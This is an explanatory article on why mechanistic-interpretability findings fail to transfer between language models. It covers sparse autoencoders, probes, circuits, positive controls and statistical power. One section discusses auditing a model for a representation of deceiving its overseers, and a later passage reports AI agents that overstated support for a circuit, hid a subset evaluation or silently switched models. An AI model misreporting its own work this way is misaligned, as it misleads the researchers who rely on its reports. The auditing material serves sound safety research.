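# Telling a weak interpretability method from a different model when results fail to transfer

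## What can go wrong when a finding does not carry over to another model

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers and connections inside a neural network to learn how it produces its output. Most of their findings concern one language model at a time. For example, a team might report that some pattern inside a model tracks whether a statement is true, or that a handful of components carry out a grammatical task. When other researchers look for the same thing in another model, they often find it only weakly or not at all. The second model may work differently, but the method may also have suited it poorly, or the researchers may have used too little data and compute to fit the method.

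The subject model is the network under study. The tool is the interpretability method, together with its implementation and settings. The training budget includes the examples and optimisation steps used to fit the tool and, for some tools, the size of a learned dictionary.

### What the tools read

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates that vector. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both read the running vector and add their output to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at layer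 $l$ as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attn}(x^{l}) + \text{mlp}\big(x^{l} + \text{attn}(x^{l})\big)$$

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the input and everything that earlier layers added. A model's activations are the numbers it computes for each token, whether in the residual stream or inside the blocks.

Single activations are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than the activation vector has dimensions. The architecture also doesn't favor any particular set of coordinates for the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that one could rotate the whole space and preserve the computation. So a direction that stands for "French text" in one model is,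 as far as anyone can tell in advance, an arbitrary direction in a separately trained model. Researchers need a tool to find the concept again in the second model.

### Four kinds of tool

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Given an activation vector $x$, an encoder computes a longer vector $f$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$:

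$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Zhang and colleagues put the usual length of $f$ at 16 to 128 times that of $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and a feature is one such dictionary entry, active to the degree that $f$ indicates. Training typically minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

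where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises a lack of sparsity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off.

The older way to enforce sparsity is the L1 penalty, which takes $S$ to be the sum of the entries of $f$, with a $\sigma$ that sets negative values to zero. This is easy to train, but it penalises large values as well as numerous ones, so the SAE underestimates how strongly a feature is present. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each entry its own learned threshold. Their JumpReLU function passes values above the threshold unchanged and zeroes the others, and their penalty counts the active entries (the L0 norm). This count has no gradient to train on,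 so they estimate one from values close to the threshold. All these variants have settings, such as $\lambda$ or $k$, that researchers choose on particular activations, and a good choice for one subject model may be poor for another.

Two figures commonly describe how well an SAE has trained. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

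Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, so the fraction, called the variance unexplained, compares the SAE's error with that of always guessing the mean. The other figure is the share of dead features, meaning dictionary entries that never activate on any input. Researchers can't test every input, so they use cut-offs, which differ between papers. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, while Barez and colleagues suggest an activation rate below 0.01%. A feature that activates on 500 of 10 million tokens (0.005%) is dead only under the second rule, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

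It helps to use "feature" for the dictionary entry and "concept" for whatever the entry may stand for. Usage varies; Barez and colleagues, for example, apply "feature" to any structure in activation space that tracks a concept and affects behaviour. A dictionary can lack an entry for a concept the model has, and can also contain entries that correspond to nothing the model uses.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is true. Unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples and a concept chosen beforehand, but it takes little compute and tests for that concept directly. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, though not that the model uses it.

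A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. To search for one, researchers typically take a clean input, on which the model performs the task, and a corrupted input, which they change just enough to break the performance. They then score each connection. In a method that Zhang and colleagues describe, edge attribution patching, the score of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

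$$S(u \to v) \approx \big(a_u(\text{clean}) - a_u(\text{corrupted})\big)\cdot \frac{\partial R}{\partial z_v}$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$, $z_v$ is the input of $v$, and $R$ measures performance on the task. The score is large when $u$ behaves differently on the two inputs and $v$'s input matters to the result. Researchers keep the connections above some threshold, switch off or replace the rest, and check how much of the full model's behaviour survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. The circuit that comes out depends on the choice of corrupted input, the measure $R$ and the threshold, as well as on the model.

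Circuits can also run between dictionary features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces such circuits with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a sparse dictionary that reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts contributions to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers replace the MLPs with the CLT and trace which features feed which others on a given prompt. Barez and colleagues count $L(L+1)/2$ decoders for a model with $L$ layers, which gives 171 for 18 layers and 666 for 36. An equally good fit therefore takes more resources on a deeper subject model.

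Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to its activations while it runs, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$. Researchers often compute $v$ as the mean activation on prompts that elicit the behaviour minus the mean on prompts that elicit its opposite, but they can also use an SAE feature's direction. They usually have to find $\alpha$ by trial and error, so a failure to steer a second model may only mean that they used the first model's $\alpha$.

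### Refitting a tool, carrying it over, and the distance between models

"The finding did not transfer" can describe two different experiments. In one, researchers refit the tool by training a new SAE or probe on the second model's activations, or by running the circuit search again, and look for something that matches the original. In the other, they reuse the fitted tool, feeding the second model's activations to the first model's SAE or probe, or adding the first model's steering direction to the second model's activations. Reuse requires the two activation spaces to line up, or a learned map between them. If it fails, the coordinates may just differ between the models, so the failure is little evidence that the second model lacks the concept. Refitting avoids that problem, but its result depends on the new run's budget and on chance.

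Refitting also raises the question of what counts as a match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways mechanisms in two models may correspond: they may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a corresponding region of weight or activation space. Trott treats doing the same job as the minimum. A mechanism that does the same job can still sit at a different depth, where a team that searches only the original layer will miss it.

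A finding's failure to carry over is more surprising when the two models are similar. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data.

- Transfer across seeds changes the least among separately trained models. A seed is the random starting point of a training run or sampling step, and here the architecture and the data stay the same.
- Transfer across sizes changes the width and usually the depth of the network, often with the same data.
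- Transfer across families, such as from Llama to Gemma, changes nearly everything at once, including the data and the way the model splits text into tokens.
- Transfer to a fine-tuned model is a special case, because the second model begins as a copy of the first and then trains further. The coordinates start out identical, so carrying a tool over has a fair chance.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), like the models they are used to study, are trained from a random seed. Barez and colleagues note that two SAEs with the same design and data but different seeds often share fewer than half their features. If a feature from one model's SAE has no counterpart in another model's, researchers should therefore ask whether it would have had one in a second SAE trained on the same model.

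### Three explanations of a weak result

Suppose a team trains an SAE on model A and finds a feature that activates when the model flatters the user. They then train an SAE with the same settings on model B, a larger model from another family, and find nothing like it. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) asks of any odd SAE result: "does that reflect interesting neural network behaviour or an SAE-imposed distortion?" When a result fails to transfer, the training budget is a third possible explanation.

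The tool may be at fault. In this case, model B represents flattery along some direction, but the SAE, with settings that worked on model A, fits B's activations poorly. The team would probably see many dead features and a poor reconstruction that further training barely improves, while a linear probe on the same activations detects flattery easily. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical SAEs had almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. If the team blames model B, it will wrongly report that B does not represent flattery. If it blames the budget, it will train a larger dictionary and may get mostly more dead features.

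The training budget may also be too small. An SAE can work on model B, but this one has too few dictionary entries, or was trained on too few tokens, to learn a separate feature for flattery. Gao and colleagues expected that a model with broad capabilities would require a large number of features, so the dictionary size that sufficed for A may be too small for B. The team might then find one broad feature for praise of any kind, and explained variance might still be rising when training stops. With a dictionary four times as large and more data, the flattery feature appears. A team that blamed the subject model would have concluded that B represents praise less finely than A does, and a team that blamed the tool would have given up on SAEs for B when a larger one would have worked. Probes have the same problem with labeled data, since a hundred examples may be enough for one model and too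 few for another.

The remaining explanation is that B itself is different. Perhaps B flatters only as a by-product of agreeing with whatever the user last wrote, and has no separate representation of flattery. Then several unrelated tools should all fail to find one, even with generous budgets, although they readily find other concepts in B. A team that blames the tool will keep adjusting it until one of hundreds of thousands of features looks enough like flattery, and will then wrongly report that the finding replicated.

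A finding may fail to transfer because the models themselves differ. The plausibility of this explanation depends on how alike trained models are, which is unsettled. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where separately trained models learn similar algorithms, from strong universality, where they also learn similar internal representations. If strong universality held, a missing feature would nearly always be due to the tool or the budget. But they judge the evidence for strong universality to be weaker, and the similarity measures behind much of it to be fragile, so real differences between models are still possible.

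Both explanations can also be true at once. Model B might represent flattery along a curve, or spread it over several layers, while model A uses a single direction. A linear probe would then do badly on B both because the models differ and because the probe can only detect linear directions. It would be wrong to conclude that B does not represent flattery. A null result like this usually supports only the narrower claim that B has no linear direction for flattery at the layer probed.

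### What a null result is worth to an auditor

When a concept matters for safety, it also matters which explanation is correct. Suppose an auditor searches a new model for a representation of deceiving its overseers and finds none. If the tool does not work on this model, the audit has produced no information. If the search budget was too small, the audit is unfinished, but the auditor can at least estimate how much more searching is needed. The result is reassuring only if the model lacks the concept.

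A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a concept is absent if the tool often misses the concept when it is present. Let $p$ be the probability that the tool finds the concept when it is present, and assume for simplicity that the tool never finds it when it is absent. If the auditor starts at even odds, the probability that the concept is present after a search that found nothing is $(1-p)/(2-p)$. With $p = 0.95$ this is about 5%. With $p = 0.3$ it is about 41%, only a little lower than the 50% before the search. The auditor may well know $p$ for the model on which they developed the tool, but that value, like the finding, may not carry over to another model.

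### When the score itself misleads

Researchers can capture something and still get a weak score, or miss it and get a strong one. Gao and colleagues give an extreme example of a misleading strong score: an SAE of unlimited width that activates one entry at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry for each, yet reveal no structure.

Scores also depend on the baseline. A common test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains, on a scale where zero is the performance with those activations set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction can score well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of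 its compute. If zeroing harms two models by different amounts, equally good reconstructions could get quite different scores.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that the model they build from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may match the original model's outputs while using different mechanisms, so they perturb features in both and compare the effects. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes one way this can happen. In a toy model whose true circuit was known, CLTs could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps that gave the same answers, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. If this happens in one language model but not in another, their circuits will look different even where the models compute the same thing.

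The score on the first model can also be the misleading one. A probe may have reached high accuracy by learning the task from its labels, without detecting anything the model uses, or a feature may have looked convincing only on the examples researchers happened to inspect. In either case, there was no real finding to carry over, and testing only the second model will not reveal this.

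## Controls that separate the tool, the training budget and the model

A replication score depends on the tool, the training budget, the subject model and the metric. An attempt to replicate a finding in a new model should change only the model, but it often changes more because researchers use whatever tools already exist for each model. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) examines SAE features in five models from three families, using SAEs from public collections. The SAEs for Gemma-3 have a Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, while those for Qwen3.5 and GPT-2 use TopK. If Gemma-3 scores differently from the others, either the model or the SAE design could be responsible.

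### A rule for assigning blame

A workable rule is to attribute the failure to the factor that restores the result when changed alone. For example, if a team trains the same kind of SAE on more activations from the same model, scores it the same way, and finds the missing feature, the original training budget was too small.

The training budget includes the choice of data, which can affect whether a result transfers even within one model. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a refusal feature that was found on chat-formatted text but failed to generalise to web text in the same model. Data can also explain failures between models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between the residual streams of 110 pairs of models and used them to transfer refusal directions and probes.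 Earlier researchers had reported that such maps fail on text from a new domain. Armstrong and colleagues derived a score for how well the fitting prompts cover the test data. The score accounts for the earlier failures, which points to the fitting prompts rather than the models as the cause.

When causes interact, two different repairs may both work. Suppose the missing feature appears when the team trains the SAE for eight times as long, but also when it keeps the original budget and changes the SAE's sparsity setting. These results show that this SAE needs more training on this model at the original setting, which is a narrower conclusion than the rule's, that both the budget and the tool are to blame. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found an interaction in experiments that gave models known quirks by several training methods, then tested how easily interpretability tools could uncover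 the quirks. Switching the base model from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training method ranked as most interpretable, so a ranking from one base model may not hold for another.

The rule also assumes that the original finding was sound. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. Over 150 text samples, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. A team looking for a matching head in another model would have started from a doubtful description. It is therefore worth rerunning the original experiment with the replication's code instead of quoting the published score. If an AI agent does the rerun, its result may match the published one partly because the agent remembers it. Haklay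 and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the components of one well-known circuit from memory.

### An example with invented numbers

The team that found a flattery feature in model A but not in model B now tests how well an SAE, represented by its best single feature, and a linear probe each separate flattering replies from neutral ones. A score of 0.50 is chance and 1.00 is perfect. The team runs both tools on both models, then retrains the SAE on B with eight times the budget. The table gives three possible outcomes. All the numbers are invented.

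| Outcome | SAE on A | SAE on B | Probe on A | Probe on B | SAE on B, 8× budget | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.57 | The SAE does not suit B |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | The SAE's budget was too small for B |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.56 | B differs, or both tools share a weakness |

The first four scores in each row compare both tools on both models. Subtracting the probe's drop between models from the SAE's drop gives $(0.90-0.55)-(0.93-0.91)=0.33$ in outcomes 1 and 2, so the loss on B is specific to the SAE. In outcome 3 the result is $-0.02$, so both tools lose about the same amount.

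The crossed comparisons are identical in outcomes 1 and 2, so the team can distinguish them only by using the larger budget. In outcome 2, either the larger budget or a switch to the probe restores the result, so the team should conclude that the SAE needs more budget than the probe does on B. It should also retrain the SAE on A with the larger budget. If A's score also rises, some gap between the models may remain.

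Outcome 3 is the easiest to misread. The SAE feature and the linear probe can both detect only linear directions, and they share a layer, a set of labelled replies, and the code that saves the activations. If any of these is wrong for B, both tools fail together, and the scores look the same as they would if B had no representation of flattery. Two SAEs usually have even more in common. According to *Size Doesn't Matter*, the usual way of scoring SAE features lets tokens with large activation vectors take up dictionary entries whatever their content, so a second SAE that scores features the same way could fail for the same reason.

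A second tool on the same activations is most useful when it doesn't rely on the assumption in doubt. For instance, a nonlinear probe can test for a curved representation. If it succeeds where the first tool failed, the activations do contain the information. If it fails too, the team can rule out only the assumptions on which the tools differ as the cause of the first tool's failure.

Published crossed comparisons usually don't vary every relevant factor. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) covers 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three base models, using five SAE designs at six sparsity levels. All the SAEs have the same dictionary size (16,384 entries) and training text. The comparison can separate the effect of the SAE design from that of the base model, but it can't show whether one of the models needed a larger dictionary.

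### Repeating the scoring

An SAE's score can depend more on how it is evaluated than on its design. A popular way to score SAE features is to have one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description where the feature will activate. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the describing model and the wording of the descriptions, and compared the effects with those of changing the SAE design. On Pythia-160M, for one of four metrics, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the SAE design for less than 7%. On the larger Apertus-8B, the SAE design accounted for at most 11%, on a metric where the corpus accounted for 50%.

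Average scores stayed fairly steady, which hid how much individual features' scores moved. For three of the four metrics, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. So a feature that scores well in model A and poorly in model B might also have scored poorly on a second draw from model A. van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring the same features on several draws and computing the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features. They treat anything below 0.5 as unreliable. Their experiments covered one layer per model and used one scoring model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the check takes little work.

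### Budget curves

One model may need a larger training budget than another, so a fair comparison requires fitting the tool to each model at several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the original, until doubling the budget again improves the score by no more than a change of random seed does. The team then compares the scores at which the two models level off. If model B levels off far below model A, a small budget is no longer a good explanation for the gap, which leaves the tool and the model as possible causes. If B's score is still rising at the largest budget the team can run, a small budget could still explain the gap.

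A curve covers only the part of the budget that the team varied. For example, scores may flatten as training tokens increase because the dictionary is too small. Differences in dictionary size can also create a false pattern. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) found an apparent scaling law in how strongly the links between SAE features concentrate on a few features, but it disappeared when they controlled for dictionary size.

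### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where researchers already know that the model has the property they are testing for. If the tool misses the property there, its negative results elsewhere are not evidence that the property is absent.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) has a control that worked on one model and failed on a larger one from the same family. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and labelled each feature with the next token most associated with it. They then removed the feature's contribution from the residual stream and computed

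$$t = \frac{D}{\text{SE}(D)}, \qquad D = r_{\text{own}} - r_{\text{other}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rise in prediction loss at positions associated with the feature's own token, $r_{\text{other}}$ is the rise elsewhere, and SE is the standard error. A feature passed if $t$ exceeded 1.96 and $r_{\text{own}}$ was positive. Of 405 features, 45% passed, against 0.5% of comparison features with similar activity but other labels.

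The 55% that failed may have no specific effect on their token, or the test may have missed it. To check, the researchers removed the directions along which the token's score changes fastest, which should matter by construction. On Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of them. On Pythia-410M, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so the control failed. Failing the test on Pythia-410M is therefore not evidence that a feature lacks an effect. Passing it is still evidence of an effect, because almost none of the comparison features passed. Even on Pythia-160M, the 90% probably overstates how often the test would detect the effects of ordinary features, which are likely to be weaker than those of directions chosen for their influence.

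Researchers can also use the choice of model or dataset as a control. If they build features into either one, they can count how many the tool misses. In a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, anything the tool finds must come from the architecture, the input text or the tool.

### A positive control that scored no better than chance

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures from a study of how language models refuse requests and represent morality. One test checked whether a direction, such as the one for refusal, lies inside a three-dimensional "moral" subspace. It scored each direction by the fraction of its length that falls within the subspace. The positive control used known moral directions, held out one at a time. For comparison, the test also scored random directions with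 the same covariance as the model's activations.

On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last control token before the model's reply, the known moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. The test could not distinguish moral directions from random ones at that token, so a low score for refusal would not have shown that refusal lies outside the moral subspace.

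The cause was that activations at this token vary in very few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(v_1 + v_2 + \cdots)^2}{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \cdots}$$

where $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ are the variances of the activations along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix). If $d$ directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, the ratio is $d$. If one direction carries everything, it is 1. OLMo-3 had a ratio of 14.7 at this token and 40 or more at positions in the text of the request. A random direction in a space of $D$ equally used dimensions has a fraction of about $\sqrt{k/D}$ of its length in a $k$-dimensional subspace. For $k=3$ and $D=4{,}000$ that is about 0.03, which a real moral direction could easily beat. For $D=14.7$ it is 0.45, right where the positive control landed.

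Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were similarly narrow at this point, with ratios of 8.6, 10.2 and 9.4. The test can still have some power when the ratio is low. On GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the known moral directions scored 0.53 and the random ones 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore uses the ratio only to flag positions that need checking, and judges whether the test works there by comparing the positive control with the random directions.

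### Random directions that all look alike

The comparison with random directions can also fail. At positions in the request text, the highest-variance coordinate of the residual stream carries 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3. Random directions that match the covariance of Qwen's activations therefore nearly all point along that one coordinate. The 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between such directions was 0.995 on Qwen and 0.90 on Llama, where 1 means the same direction. For projection onto the moral subspace, the 95th percentile was 0.92 on Qwen and 0.36 on Llama. Reblitz-Richardson reports 0.26 for OLMo-3.

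A real direction can exceed a threshold of 0.92 by only a very small margin. The same code could therefore give a positive result on OLMo-3 and a null result on Qwen even if both models represented the concept equally well.

Reblitz-Richardson's main repair is to rescale every coordinate to the same variance before computing anything. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 on Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 on Llama. A sound repair should leave OLMo-3's result unchanged, and this one did. But rescaling can flatten real structure. In one test of the refusal direction, rescaling put refusal above its controls (0.20 against 0.10), while removing the dominant coordinates put it below them (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). When the repairs disagree like this, Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the token position or the prompt format rather than choosing between them.

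Two other failures involved the conditions of measurement. On Llama-3.1-8B, swapping activations between paired requests changed the model's moral judgments consistently, so the method worked, but it changed refusal erratically. The model had already refused 83% to 100% of these requests, which left little room for refusal to change. In another comparison, Llama and OLMo-3 seemed to differ greatly in how easily refusal could be switched on or off. The difference was 1.03 on Reblitz-Richardson's measure at layer 16, by which point Llama had already settled on its answer, but 0.26 at layer 12.

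This evidence all comes from one research program, and each failure appeared on only one or two of the four models. The paper also lists only failures that someone caught, so it gives no estimate of how common they are. Still, the checks take little effort, and the arithmetic behind the narrow-token failure would apply to any model.

### The smallest effect a study could detect

A null result should come with the smallest effect that the study had a good chance of detecting. When two methods face the same $n$ test items, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, computes this minimum detectable effect as

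$$\text{MDE} = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{n}}$$

where $p_{\text{disc}}$ is the share of items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the two $z$ values add up to 2.80. Suppose probes on models A and B classify the same 400 replies, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the replies. The study can then reliably detect a difference of 4.4 percentage points. If exactly one is right on 30%, the limit rises to 7.7 points. Halving either figure takes four times as many replies.

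The formula allows for chance in the choice of items but not for variation between training runs, which can be large. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and measured how far the strongest links between its SAE features moved. The distance from the original model was about 0.06, but fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Chen and colleagues also proved that if the original model counts as just one more run under the null hypothesis, $k$ reruns cannot give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$. With four reruns, the p-value is therefore at least 0.20, however large the gap. A light reinforcement-learning recipe moved the links no further from the original model than its own reruns differed from each other. Chen and colleagues call this a non-detection rather than an absence of change, and it is informative only because the same measure had detected ordinary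 fine-tuning.

An effect that passes the detection limit in one model but not in another also doesn't show that the models differ, because the effects may be equally large but measured with different precision. Reblitz-Richardson recommends a confidence interval for the difference between the two effects. More data won't always narrow the interval enough. For requests that Llama nearly always refused, a calculation from existing data gave an interval from −2.3 to 4.9 for the ratio of interest, and no feasible sample would have resolved it.

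### Coding errors

A bug in a tool's implementation is a tool failure, and some bugs appear only on certain models. Reblitz-Richardson split the refusal signal in the residual stream into contributions from each attention head and MLP. The ratio of their sum to the whole signal should be 1, as it is on Llama and Qwen. On OLMo-3 it was 3.05, because the code skipped the normalisation that OLMo-3 applies to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. An automatic check passed this result because it required only a ratio of at least 0.90. With the normalisation included, the ratio was 0.9999.

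Hardware can also affect the results. Chen and colleagues found that rebuilding their feature links on a different type of GPU shifted the results by about as much as changing the seed. They had first claimed that longer training with a method called DPO steadily increased the number of runs outside the rerun range, because the counts rose from 0 to 2 to 4 out of 4 in data that mixed GPU types. They withdrew the claim after the counts on a single GPU type were 3, 1 and 3.

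In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by rerunning the code as well as reading the write-up. They applied it to 30 research outputs: ten replications of known results by AI agents, ten open-ended projects by AI agents, and ten code repositories by human researchers. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results. The agent caught 67 of the 87 issues that human experts found in the same outputs, and reported 51 more.

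The 90% figure overstates how many results were wrong, because the checklist counted duplicated code as a failure and an output failed an item if any of three automated runs failed it. Only one expert, a study author, reviewed each output. The individual errors are more informative. One AI-generated replication reported a circuit's score from the first 20 examples without disclosing this, and the score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on the full dataset. Another concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a known circuit, although the circuit alone scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. In a third project, the code switched to GPT-2 Medium when the intended model failed to load, so the subject model changed.

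## Training budget: dictionary size, data and sparsity

An SAE with too small a training budget can make a model look as if it has no clean features. When the dictionary has too few entries, each entry has to cover several concepts, and concepts rare in the training text get no entry. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of nine sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In one dictionary with 4,096 entries, a single feature activated both on the word "transform" in mathematical text and on questions about the robots of the Transformers franchise. The dictionary with 131,072 entries had separate features for the franchise, for electrical transformers and for geometric operations such as rotations. A researcher with only the small dictionary might have concluded that the model doesn't separate these concepts.

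Peng and colleagues also have a theory of which concepts a small dictionary picks up. Suppose that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set of $M$, and that direction $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of the inputs, with the most common directions numbered first. They prove that, as long as no two directions always occur together, a well-trained dictionary with $m$ entries and suitable sparsity recovers direction $i$ whenever

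$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. A larger dictionary makes the sum on the right smaller, so it reaches further down the list. Real models may not satisfy the assumption, but the prediction held up fairly well on these two: about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Most of a small dictionary can therefore be sound, while the concepts an auditor cares about, such as flattery or deception, are too rare to be in it.

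### Larger subject models need larger dictionaries

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how an SAE's error on GPT-4 activations depends on the number of dictionary entries $n$ and the number of active entries per token $k$. For SAEs trained until they stopped improving, they fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

where $L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained. With their fitted values and $k=32$, this comes to roughly

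$$L \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The first term shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows, and halving it takes about 70 times as many entries. The second term, the irreducible error, does not shrink, so the fit implies that any dictionary using 32 entries per token leaves at least a fifth of the variance unexplained. With $k=128$ the irreducible error falls to 0.18 and the exponent rises to 0.22, so additional entries help more when more of them can be active. Gao and colleagues had not expected an irreducible term, and suggested that part of the activations might be unstructured noise.

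They also trained SAEs on a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. At $k=32$, larger subject models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the exponent was worse, so error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. If the exponent were 0.12 on some larger model (an invented figure) instead of 0.163, halving the first term would take about 320 times as many entries instead of 70. A team that moves to a model four times as large and makes the dictionary four times as large may therefore still get a higher error than before.

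Gao and colleagues held $k$ fixed, which may put larger models at a disadvantage if they have more concepts active on each token. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead raises $k$ with the length of the activation vector when comparing Llama and Qwen models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It found more features in larger models, which it attributes to those models containing more separable factors. That may be right, but $k$ also grew with model size, so the feature counts can't cleanly separate the effect of $k$ from a difference between the models.

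A larger dictionary also needs more training. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to converge grows as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, so a dictionary eight times as large needs about four times the tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found on Claude 3 Sonnet that when compute is limited, the best use of additional compute is to increase both dictionary size and training steps, with dictionary size growing somewhat faster.

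The nominal dictionary size can also be misleading. Templeton and colleagues had about 2% dead features with 1 million entries, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million, so their largest dictionary had only about 12 million live entries. Gao and colleagues kept dead features to 7% in a 16-million-entry dictionary on GPT-4, using a different initialisation and an additional loss term. Budget isn't the only cause of dead features, since offsets in the activations can also produce them. When two replications report the same dictionary size, the number of live entries in each is worth checking.

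### Unique activations and repeated ones

An SAE "trained on a billion tokens" may have seen a billion different activations, or ten million activations a hundred times each. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, varied the total number of activations shown and the number of distinct ones separately. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using four dictionary sizes (16k to 128k entries), three totals (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations shown), and eight sizes for the stored set they were drawn from. Depending on the run, the SAE saw each stored activation between 1 and 128 times. All 96 used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active entries across a batch, here at 32.

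Repeating a stored set of activations can't add a concept that is missing from it. If a concept occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, and the tokens are independent, a set of $U$ activations contains no example of it with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a concept that occurs once per million tokens, a set of one million has a 37% chance of containing no example. Activations from the same text are correlated, so this is only a rough guide, but the measurements are consistent with it. With 128 million presentations, the 16k dictionary explained 58.0% of the variance when trained on one million activations repeated 128 times, and 63.9% when every activation was new.

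To put both kinds of data on one scale, Koriagin and colleagues convert a set of $U$ activations, with $R = N_{\text{total}}/U - 1$ repeats, into an effective count:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

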